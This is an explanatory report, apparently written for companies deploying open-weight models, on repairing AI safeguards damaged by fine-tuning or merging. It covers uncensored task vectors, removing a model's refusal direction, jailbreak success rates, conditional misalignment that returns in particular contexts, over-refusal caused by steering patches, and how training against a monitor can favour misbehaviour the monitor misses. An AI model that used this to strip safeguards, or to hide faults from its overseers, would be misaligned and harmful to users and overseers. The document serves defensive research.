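A second case shows why the repairer needs tests that match the product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a deployer might accept. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A weight patch combined with steering raised the general refusal rate to 97.5%, higher than before the fine-tuning.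 However, 83.3% of the lending answers still cited such characteristics, which a bank that checked only general refusals would miss.

Seth and colleagues based their advice on damage they had caused themselves with a known recipe. They don't know whether the advice applies to a downloaded model with an unknown history, like the pharmacy chain's. The chain would also need a separate commercial licence to use the library in its business, since the free licence covers only uses such as research and auditing.

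### What outsiders have repaired so far

Most documented repairs of other people's models come from research groups. BatsResearch, for example, published less toxic versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B on Hugging Face. Arif and colleagues used these as the safer models for training their prefixes, which also tested them independently.

| Model | Openings with a toxic continuation, original and repaired | Knowledge, original and repaired |
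|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% → 26.7% | 45.7% → 44.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% → 17.5% | 66.0% → 65.6% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% → 7.5% | 49.4% → 48.2% |

Anyone can download the repaired model, and people who did not make it have run before-and-after tests. That is about the best a community repair can offer a deployer, but this one covers only toxic language, and all three models are now old.

Outsiders have also reused each other's tools. Han and Takahashi used the inventors' released material to test two earlier repairs on the same eight Llama models as their own adapter. SafetyLock, which steers a model's internal activity, improved safety by 5.8 points but lowered the over-refusal score by 13.8 and general ability by 6.2. RESTA, which adds a task vector, improved safety by 5.9 points and the over-refusal score by 1.6, and matched the adapter's overall gain of 2.3. The inventors of both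 methods had originally tested them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. SafetyLock's side effects are a reason for deployers to want results on models that other people have published.

Published models with their safeguards removed far outnumber documented repairs with published tests. The publication Transformer reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks* (2026) that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. That is a small share of all derivatives, since the Qwen models alone had more than 150,000 by August. The number doesn't show how thoroughly the safeguards were removed or how many people use the models. Repairs can't be counted exactly, because someone who publishes a more cautious model may not describe it as a repair.

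One likely reason is that someone who removes a model's safeguards gets answers they want, while someone who restores them mostly protects others. Repairs are also harder to check. A few questions can show that a model no longer refuses, but a repairer has to show that it refuses harmful requests, still answers harmless ones and hasn't lost its other abilities. Han and Takahashi make a similar point about how hard it is to prove that a defence works.

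Knowing how safeguards work inside a model helps people remove them as well as repair them. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, after a review for possible misuse. Until more repaired models are available, a company like the pharmacy chain will usually have to apply a published method to its own copy and do the testing itself.

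## Model merging as repair and as a source of damage

The quick weight patches that Seth and colleagues tested are a form of merging, which combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. People mostly merge models to add skills. For example, someone can combine a good general model with one fine-tuned for mathematics and another fine-tuned for programming, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Public repositories now host tens of thousands of merged models, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Merging can also weaken a model's safeguards or help restore them.

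### The arithmetic

Most merging methods use task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, the model it started from. To give the base model several skills, the person merging adds a portion of each task vector to its weights:

merged weights = base weights + *λ*₁*τ*₁ + *λ*₂*τ*₂ + …

Each *τ* is a task vector, and its coefficient *λ* sets how much of it to add.

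For example, take a base model with only two weights, (2.0, 1.0), and a version fine-tuned for mathematics, (2.6, 0.4). The task vector is (0.6, −0.6). With a coefficient of 0.5, the merged model is (2.3, 0.7). If the first number controls mathematical skill and the second controls refusal, the merge adds some skill and weakens refusal. Someone who knew this could set the second number in the task vector to zero before merging. The merged model would then be (2.3, 1.0), which adds the same skill without weakening refusal.

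In real models, refusal depends on combinations of many weights that may also serve other abilities, and researchers can only estimate which combinations matter. Behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so half of a task vector may preserve nearly all of a skill or almost none of it.

The common merging methods differ mainly in how they combine the weights or prepare the task vectors:

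- Linear averaging takes a weighted average of the models' weights.
- SLERP moves from one model's weights to another's along an arc instead of a straight line.
- TIES discards the smallest changes. If two task vectors would push a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the direction with more total change behind it.
- DARE discards a random share *p* of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − *p* to make up for the loss.

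All of these methods combine weights position by position, so they need models with identical internal structure. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the models should also share a base model. Two models that started from different random weights can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would then combine units that do unrelated things. Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually keep its units in the same order.

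They also stay close together, which limits the damage. If *d* is the distance between two models' weights and *L* is a limit on how sharply the error can curve, the average of the two models has an error at most

*Ld*²/8

above the mean of their separate errors. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the possible extra error. In practice, a repairer can't take a task vector from a Llama model and add it to a Qwen model.

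### What 120 merged models showed

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging an unsafe model with safe ones could make the result unsafe. Their remedy was to generate safety examples and use them to optimise each new merge. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that risky models can also be hard to recognise beforehand, because someone can prepare models that refuse harmful requests on their own but become unsafe once merged.

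Ma and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of someone who only wants to add a skill. They started with three base models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests, while Mistral-7B answered nearly half of them. To each model they added either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" task vector, which came from a public model whose refusals someone had removed. With four merging methods and five coefficients, this made 120 merged models.

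Each model then received 400 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two AI judges both labeled it harmful. On a sample of 100 answers, this rule matched human labels 84% of the time. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the four merging methods.

| Base model and added skill | Unmerged | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
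| Qwen, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another, so the choice of models to merge should concern a deployer more than the choice of method.

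On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics skill did not raise measured harm. Both models seemed safer after merging, but most of that gain came from how the judges treated requests for copyrighted text. They had marked some answers to these requests as harmful, and merging made such answers less common. The test's official check, which looks for word-for-word copying, found none in the answers from the base model or the merged models.

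On Mistral, both skills made the model less safe, and the mathematics skill did so as much as the uncensored task vector. Ma and colleagues suggest that any merge can erode a base model's safeguards if they are already weak. That is plausible, but Mistral was the only weak base they tested this way. Merging also made Qwen, a strong base, less safe. Its attack success rate rose from 20% to 28% when they merged it with a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, the collection of harmless instructions.

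### Passing a fixed test and failing under attack

A fixed test sends every model each harmful request once, in the same words. Someone who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request and try again. Ma and colleagues therefore also ran several kinds of attack using 50 of the 400 requests, chosen at random.

In one attack, a program repeatedly adjusted its input to suit each model. On these 50 requests, the attack success rates against the Qwen models with added mathematics rose from 10–24% in the fixed test to 28–38%, while those against the corresponding Llama models stayed at 12% or below. A simpler attack using a fixed set of publicly known phrasings succeeded more often against both, at 66–76% for the Qwen models and 22–24% for the Llama models.

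The researchers repeated the simpler attack on three more base models. The table shows results with and without the mathematics skill, which they added with a coefficient of 0.6.

| Base model | Unmerged, fixed test → attack | With mathematics, fixed test → attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 76% | 10% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% → 54% | 14% → 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 64% | 2% → 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% → 16% | 14% → 14% |

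Gemma had the best score on the fixed test and one of the worst under attack. The merge did not cause this weakness, because the unmerged Gemma was just as easy to break. The smaller Qwen model was also easy to break before merging. Merging may have made the larger Qwen model worse, but the rise from 54% to 70% is a difference of only eight requests.

A deployer that finds a merged model easy to attack should therefore run the same attack on the base model before blaming the merge. If the base model is equally fragile, undoing the merge won't help. The deployer also needs to try more than one kind of attack. The program that adjusted its input succeeded against the merged Gemma only 4% of the time, so that test alone would have made the model look very safe.

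### Keeping refusal but losing judgement

A merge can preserve refusals and still damage another safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a very small model from Google. One copy learned to grade medical requests from 0 to 3 by harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests. The researchers then merged the two copies with equal coefficients.

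| Model | Requests graded correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by linear averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models kept most of the refusals but did worse at grading than random guessing, which would get 25% right. A deployer that measured only refusals would have considered these merges a success. For a pharmacy assistant, the lost skill could matter more, because the assistant has to distinguish a pharmacist's question about toxic doses from a dangerous request.

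The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not cancel each other out. But the changes from refusal training were four to five times larger in every layer than those from grading training, probably because the refusal copy had about 262,000 training examples and the grading copy only about 9,000. Halving both vectors seems to have left enough of the refusal vector to produce refusals but too little of the grading vector to produce grades.

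Choudhary and colleagues tested whether unequal amounts of training data explained this by retraining the refusing copy on only 9,000 examples. With three of the methods, the merged models still graded at most 10.5% of requests correctly. The combination of DARE and TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The data imbalance is therefore only part of the explanation. The experiment covered one small model, and a larger coefficient for the grading skill might have given a better balance.

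### Adding a safety vector

If fine-tuning has made a model less safe, a repairer can try to restore its safety by adding a correction to its weights. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) proposed a method for this called RESTA. Han and Takahashi later compared it with their Safety Direction Adapter.

The repairer first needs a safety vector. Subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version would capture helpfulness as well as safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of the safe model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to answer harmful questions. This removed its safeguards but kept most of its other abilities. The safe model's weights minus this copy's weights gave the safety vector *δ*, which they added to the damaged model:

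repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + *γδ*

In the two-number example, the damaged model is (2.3, 0.7). If the safety vector is (0, 0.6) and *γ* is 0.5, the repaired model is (2.3, 1.0). A smaller *γ* would repair only part of the damage, and a larger one would raise refusal above its original level. The researchers used 0.5 throughout.

They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned on programming, mathematics, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three existing tests. The original model's rate was about 1.5%.

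| Fine-tuning method | Harmful answers before repair | After repair | Average loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 18.6% | 5.1% | 2.41% |
| All weights | 9.2% | 1.5% | 0.47% |

The repair was less complete on a broader set of 550 harmful questions that the researchers wrote. After the repair, models fine-tuned with adapters gave harmful answers to 12.2% of these questions, down from 33.6% but well above the original model's 2.2%. In Vietnamese, the rate fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original. A company that serves customers in several languages would have to test the repair in each of them.

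Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only Llama-2-7B and left open whether the method would work as well on other models. One drawback is that someone has to create an unsafe model to get the safety vector. The repairer can delete that model afterwards and reuse the vector on other models fine-tuned from the same base.

### Blending only the damaged layers

RESTA changes the whole model, including layers where fine-tuning has not reduced safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective method for models fine-tuned with adapters. The repairer trains a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then blends it into only the layers that seem less safe after fine-tuning.

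To find those layers, the repairer compares a safety-trained model with its pretrained version. For each layer, the difference between their weights, *V*, serves as an estimate of what safety training changed. The repairer then takes the change Δ*W* that fine-tuning made to that layer and calculates

*ρ* = cos(Δ*W*, *C*Δ*W*), where *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖

Here *C* emphasises the part of the change that lies along the safety directions, ‖*V*‖ is the size of *V*, and cos measures how closely two changes point the same way. A low *ρ* means that fine-tuning moved the layer in a direction unrelated to safety training or opposed to it. If *ρ* is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the repairer replaces the layer's change with a blend:

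*α*Δ*W* + (1 − *α*)Δ*W*ₛ

where Δ*W*ₛ is the safe adapter's change to the same layer. With *α* at 0.8, the blend is 80% fine-tuned and 20% safe.

Djuhera and colleagues compared this method with their own reconstruction of RESTA. The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on questions about medical research. Each cell gives accuracy on those questions, followed by the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

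| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | After RESTA | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.2% / 5.0% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 57.1% / 5.8% | 72.2% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% / 11.3% | 78.8% / 23.5% | 75.7% / 10.3% | 79.0% / 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 73.6% / 18.2% | 79.6% / 26.0% | 75.8% / 18.5% | 80.3% / 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2% / 14.2% | 78.8% / 20.2% | 74.2% / 15.7% | 79.5% / 11.1% |

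SafeMERGE made all four models safer and kept nearly all of what they had learned. RESTA made Llama-2 safer than SafeMERGE did, but it erased most of the medical skill, which would defeat the purpose for a pharmacy chain. This loss is far larger than the one Bhardwaj and colleagues reported. The two studies used different tasks, and Djuhera and colleagues built the safety vector from other data because they could not get the original harmful examples. RESTA's side effects may depend heavily on which examples are used to build the vector.

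How the repairer chooses the layers also matters. Djuhera and colleagues tried choosing them by how far their weights had moved instead of the direction in which they had moved. On a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for mathematics, this cut accuracy from 78.2% to 42.1%, probably because the layers that had changed most were the ones that had learned the task. Choosing by direction kept accuracy at 78.5% and reduced unsafe answers further.

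SafeMERGE's merging step can run on an ordinary processor, and its safe adapter needs at most a few thousand examples, which are publicly available. A repairer can train that adapter once and use it for every model fine-tuned from the same base. A simpler option for a company that still has its own training data is to mix safety examples into it. Adding 2,500 worked almost as well as SafeMERGE on several of the models, though it did little for the medical version of Llama-2.

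All these tests used direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Given how badly the merged Qwen and Gemma models did under attack, a low rate of unsafe answers here doesn't show that a repaired model would withstand a determined user.

More recent methods are also designed to restore safety without disturbing other skills. *LSSF* (2026) extracts a small set of components from the safety vector and adds back only those. *EnchTable* (2025) gets a compact safety vector from a separate model trained on unsafe data, then limits how much that vector interferes with the fine-tuned model's task.

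### Removing harmful components before merging

It may be possible to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Ma and colleagues tried this with a method called SubSafe-Merge, which takes the harmful part out of a task vector before adding the rest. If *u* is a direction of length 1 that affects safety, the cleaned task vector is

*τ*′ = *τ* − *u*(*u* · *τ*)

In the two-number example, *u* is (0, 1) and *τ* is (0.6, −0.6). Then *u* · *τ* is −0.6, and *τ*′ is (0.6, 0), which gives the undamaged merge of (2.3, 1.0).

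The researchers estimated the safety directions by comparing each base model with a public version that someone had modified to stop refusing requests. To check the estimate, they removed the main safety direction from Qwen. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 20% to 64%, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge each fell by only one point. This is good evidence that the direction mainly affects refusal.

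Next, they merged uncensored models into the three bases with a coefficient of 0.6. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate on the fixed test, then the rate under the attack that adjusts its input.

| Base model | Unmerged | Ordinary merge | Merge after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20% / 48% | 46% / 54% | 18% / 36% |
| Llama | 17% / 22% | 31% / 34% | 18% / 16% |
| Mistral | 48% / 50% | 59% / 68% | 48% / 66% |

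On the fixed test, the method returned all three models to about the level of their bases, and their mathematics scores stayed within two points of those after an ordinary merge. Adding less of the uncensored task vector to Qwen worked less well, leaving an attack success rate of about 26% even with a coefficient of 0.2. But under attack, Mistral remained almost as vulnerable as after the ordinary merge. The lower attack success rates for Qwen and Llama don't show that they became more resistant than their bases, since the simpler attack succeeded on Qwen 76% of the time both before merging and after the repair.

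A variant of SafeMERGE that discards whole layers of the task vector did equally well on the fixed test. The harmful changes here were concentrated in 57 of 339 layers, so discarding those layers had about the same effect as removing a direction from each of them.

SubSafe-Merge's main weakness is that it detects only the kind of damage used to estimate the safety directions. The uncensored models in the main test came from the same source as the models used for that estimate, and about 99% of their changes lay along the safety directions, compared with about 0.1% for skills such as mathematics, medicine and law. But the overlap was also about 0.1% for another uncensored model, made by ordinary fine-tuning. Merging that model into Qwen raised the attack success rate to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced it only to 45%. A third model, with an overlap of 32%, raised the rate to 62%, and the method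 reduced it to 42%.

Ma and colleagues also checked six public uncensored versions of Qwen. Five answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but only one had a high overlap with the safety directions. Screening downloaded models by this overlap would have rated two of the dangerous ones as harmless as a mathematics skill. Testing each model with harmful requests before merging would have exposed all five.

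### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Merging can also correct faults caused by a developer's own post-training, such as overconfidence. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answers gets about 90% of them right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that post-training badly damaged calibration in every model checked. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a knowledge test rose from 2 percentage points to 53.

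Blending each post-trained model with its pretrained version reduced the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult science questions, a blend with 70% of the weight on the post-trained model cut the gap from 32.0 points to 6.5. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 33.0%, above the pretrained model's 31.5%. Larger models benefited more than small ones. A more reliable measure of confidence could help a pharmacy assistant decide which questions to pass to a pharmacist.

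But the pretrained model has not had safety training, so blending it in can weaken the safeguards. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rose as they increased the pretrained model's share of the blend, although no blend was less safe than the pretrained model. A deployer could look for a blend that corrects most of the overconfidence with an acceptable loss of safety, but would need both models' weights.

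## Whether a fix removes the fault or hides it

Whoever patches a model usually judges the patch by testing the model again. A clean result may mean that the fault is gone, or that it is now too rare to show up in the test or appears only in situations the test left out. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its assistant until it correctly answers 200 questions about taking flu powder with paracetamol. The assistant might still recommend both products to a customer who asks what to pack for a ski trip, because none of the 200 questions resembled that one.

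Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain, is useful for testing fixes. Researchers can create it deliberately, so they know what caused it and can measure it before and after a fix.

### How the fault arises

Researchers start with a well-behaved model and fine-tune it on several thousand examples of one kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws or wrong advice about health. They then ask it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment.

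Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation based on GPT-4o's internal activity in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. One of these is normally active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

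Not every model develops the fault. Among open-weight models trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found it in two, both from families with more than 200 billion weights. Training on bad medical and financial advice has produced it in much smaller models.

### Recovery after a few good examples

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they instead used correct health advice, a different subject, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of good examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

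The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues think that good examples from another subject may mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading, without undoing what the model first learned. They warn that their results don't show that a little fine-tuning can cure other kinds of misalignment.

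Later experiments support the main finding. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights misaligned by training them on 12 sets of bad examples, one for each combination of three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Training on good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought the misalignment rate close to zero on 240 questions covering 29 subjects.

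The content of the good examples still matters. When Epifano repaired a model that had learned bad medical advice, correct medical answers worked much better than ordinary conversations with answers of similar length. But even after the better repairs, the quality of the model's medical answers was 10.5 to 12.8 points below the original model's score of 85.5 out of 100.

Other attempts at recovery have gone worse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes repeatedly misaligning and realigning a Llama 3.1 model. Training on a well-known human preference dataset lowered the model's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and after several rounds the score settled at about 0.77. Training on the same questions with the good and bad answers swapped worked best, but even that did not simply reverse the damage.

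### When answer length explains the recovery

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, challenge the evidence for rapid recovery. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the results looked even better than OpenAI's. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

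They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. A possible reason is that the model had partly learned to associate long answers with good advice and short answers with bad advice. If so, training on long answers would change which behavior the model showed without removing the bad one.

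Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is unreal. Their evidence is limited to one model and eight test questions, and they give no number in the text for how much recovery remained after the correction.

Epifano's experiment suggests that answer length can't explain all recovery. It used the same Qwen model, and the corrected answers had to be within 25% of the length of the bad ones. The misalignment rate still fell by 26 points. But Epifano used 1,712 corrected answers, not 40, so recovery may be real but slower than it first appeared. Anyone who repairs a model with good examples should match their length and format to those of the bad ones, or the test may measure a change of style.

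### A fault that returns in the right context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a repaired model can behave well on standard questions but still misbehave when part of the prompt resembles the bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In the experiment closest to an ordinary repair, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked the repaired model the eight standard questions, none of which is about programming, and almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

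The researchers collected 100 answers to each question from three separately trained models, or 2,400 in total. About ten answers were misaligned with the coding prompt and one without it. The ratio between the two rates is imprecise, because one more misaligned answer without the prompt would have halved it. Even with the coding prompt, the repaired model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, far less often than an unrepaired one. But its owner might see the standard results and wrongly believe the fault was gone.

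The effects were larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one round of training. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% without it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

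Developers' own methods can have the same weakness. Anthropic has trained Claude using inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a prompt during training that asks for or excuses a bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it when the prompt is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour could return under the original prompt, under similar harmless prompts, and sometimes even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own answers, or including its reasoning in the training data, reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it. Both changes brought the experiments closer to Anthropic's practice.

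An Anthropic experiment applied safety training to models that had learned to cheat in training. Safety training with chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial. They knew which context to try because they had chosen the bad data. A tester who doesn't know what the model was trained on is unlikely to guess that a Python template or a fishing trip matters. Epifano did not test for conditional misalignment and acknowledges that it could affect the repairs in that study too.

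### How many clean answers are enough

Even with the right context, a rare fault can escape a short test. The chance that *n* independent answers all miss a fault with rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Without the coding prompt, the repaired GPT-4o misbehaved in about 0.04% of answers. A tester who collected 1,000 of them would see no fault with a probability of

0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about two times in three. With the coding prompt, the chance of missing the fault falls to 1.6%.

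To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean answers to bring the chance of missing the fault down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean answers, and ruling out 0.04% takes about 7,500. A limit of 0.1% may still be too high for a busy product, since it would allow up to 1,000 bad answers in a million conversations.

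Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to published safety tests. A test with 313 prompts would miss a fault with a rate of 0.1% about 73% of the time, but 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Kaur concludes that ordinary tests can give good evidence about common faults, but no test of a practical size can do so for very rare ones.

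Better prompts can help more than additional ones. In an illustrative example from Kaur, a testing procedure would expose a fault in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One clean run of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would when distinguishing a fault rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the procedure has to separate safe models from unsafe ones. If it broke nearly every model, a failure would be little evidence about whether the patch had worked.

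The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to one question usually aren't. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 30 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.1. A standard correction divides the 3,000 answers by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent answers. That is only enough to rule out rates above roughly 1.1%. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more by asking many different questions a few times each.

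A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will produce about three false alarms in a test of 3,000 answers, so a person needs to read every flagged answer. A grader that misses half the bad answers doubles the number of tests needed.

### What a sound check includes

A tester should first try to reproduce the original failure, using the same prompt, settings and tools as the person who reported it. For the invented recipe model that sometimes got the salt wrong, that means repeating all 200 of the home cook's attempts, because a few correct answers would show very little.

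The tester then needs to vary the context. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. If a model learned to give bad financial advice, the fault may therefore be more likely to appear in its advice on sport than in its summaries of financial news. The tester should also copy the format of the training examples, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Python template.

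Someone with the weights can examine the model's internal activity for signs of contexts that may revive a fault. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the training context. A tester who knows that context could use this similarity to choose which prompts to try first. Internal activity can also give an early warning. Wang and colleagues found that the feature linked to bad characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's misalignment rate was still 0%. But they already knew which fault to look for, and it is unclear how well the method would find an unexpected one.

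A single score can hide which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and applies it to eight open-weight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. A patch could therefore reduce deception but increase discrimination, leaving the overall score unchanged. Domingues and colleagues compare each model with its earlier version on the same items, and measure whether it has become less capable or more likely to refuse.

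Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchBench* that these side effects need their own tests. They collected 400 cases in which an open-weight model had given a harmful answer. For each case they wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. They tried four patches that steer the model's internal activity. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

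| Patch | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST lowered the knowledge score by only 0.07 points, so a tester who checked only harmful requests and general knowledge would have seen almost no side effects. But the patched model refused 29% of the similar harmless requests, up from 3%. On another model, Gemma-3-4B, the same patch lowered the knowledge score by 0.5 points and the score on harmless requests by 22 points. For the pharmacy chain, this would mean refusing some ordinary questions about safe doses.

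A fix can avoid over-refusal and still reduce a model's general ability. With AlphaSteer applied, the small model Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.5% of harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of harmless ones, but its knowledge score fell by 4.9 points. A sound check has to cover both over-refusal and general ability, and the ability test has to resemble the product's real work. Epifano's models all scored within one point of the original on multiple-choice medical tests, but the quality of their written medical advice differed by more than 50 points.

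A patch can also create a fault where nobody had reported one. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that training on good behaviour in one context can cause bad behaviour in another that the model treats as similar. For example, a pharmacy assistant trained to reassure adults about minor side effects might reassure the parent of a sick baby in the same way.

### Why someone else should test the patch

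An honest repairer can still publish a misleading test result. Suppose a repairer tries ten patches, each of which leaves a fault in 0.3% of answers, and tests each on 500 answers. Each patch has about a 22% chance of showing no faults, so there is a 92% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the repairer will publish that one. A new test that wasn't used to choose the patch would correct for this luck.

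Training against a test creates a more serious problem. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study training that penalises only the misbehaviour a monitor detects. If the monitor catches some forms of a fault less often than others, training can favour the forms it catches less often. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may think the AI model has improved. Hochberg finds that removing whatever rewarded the misbehaviour, for example by repairing a faulty training task, doesn't favour the forms that are harder to detect.

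Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one. Suppose they catch obvious faults equally often and raise no false alarms. If they catch hidden faults at rates *d*₁ and *d*₂, and a share *h* of all runs contains a hidden fault, the difference between the shares of runs they flag is

(*d*₂ − *d*₁)*h*

If the training monitor catches 10% of hidden faults and the independent one catches 60%, a difference of one percentage point in the share of runs they flag implies that 2% of runs contain a hidden fault. Someone would first have to measure both monitors' error rates to make this estimate. Agreement between the monitors doesn't prove that the model has no hidden faults, since both may miss the same ones.

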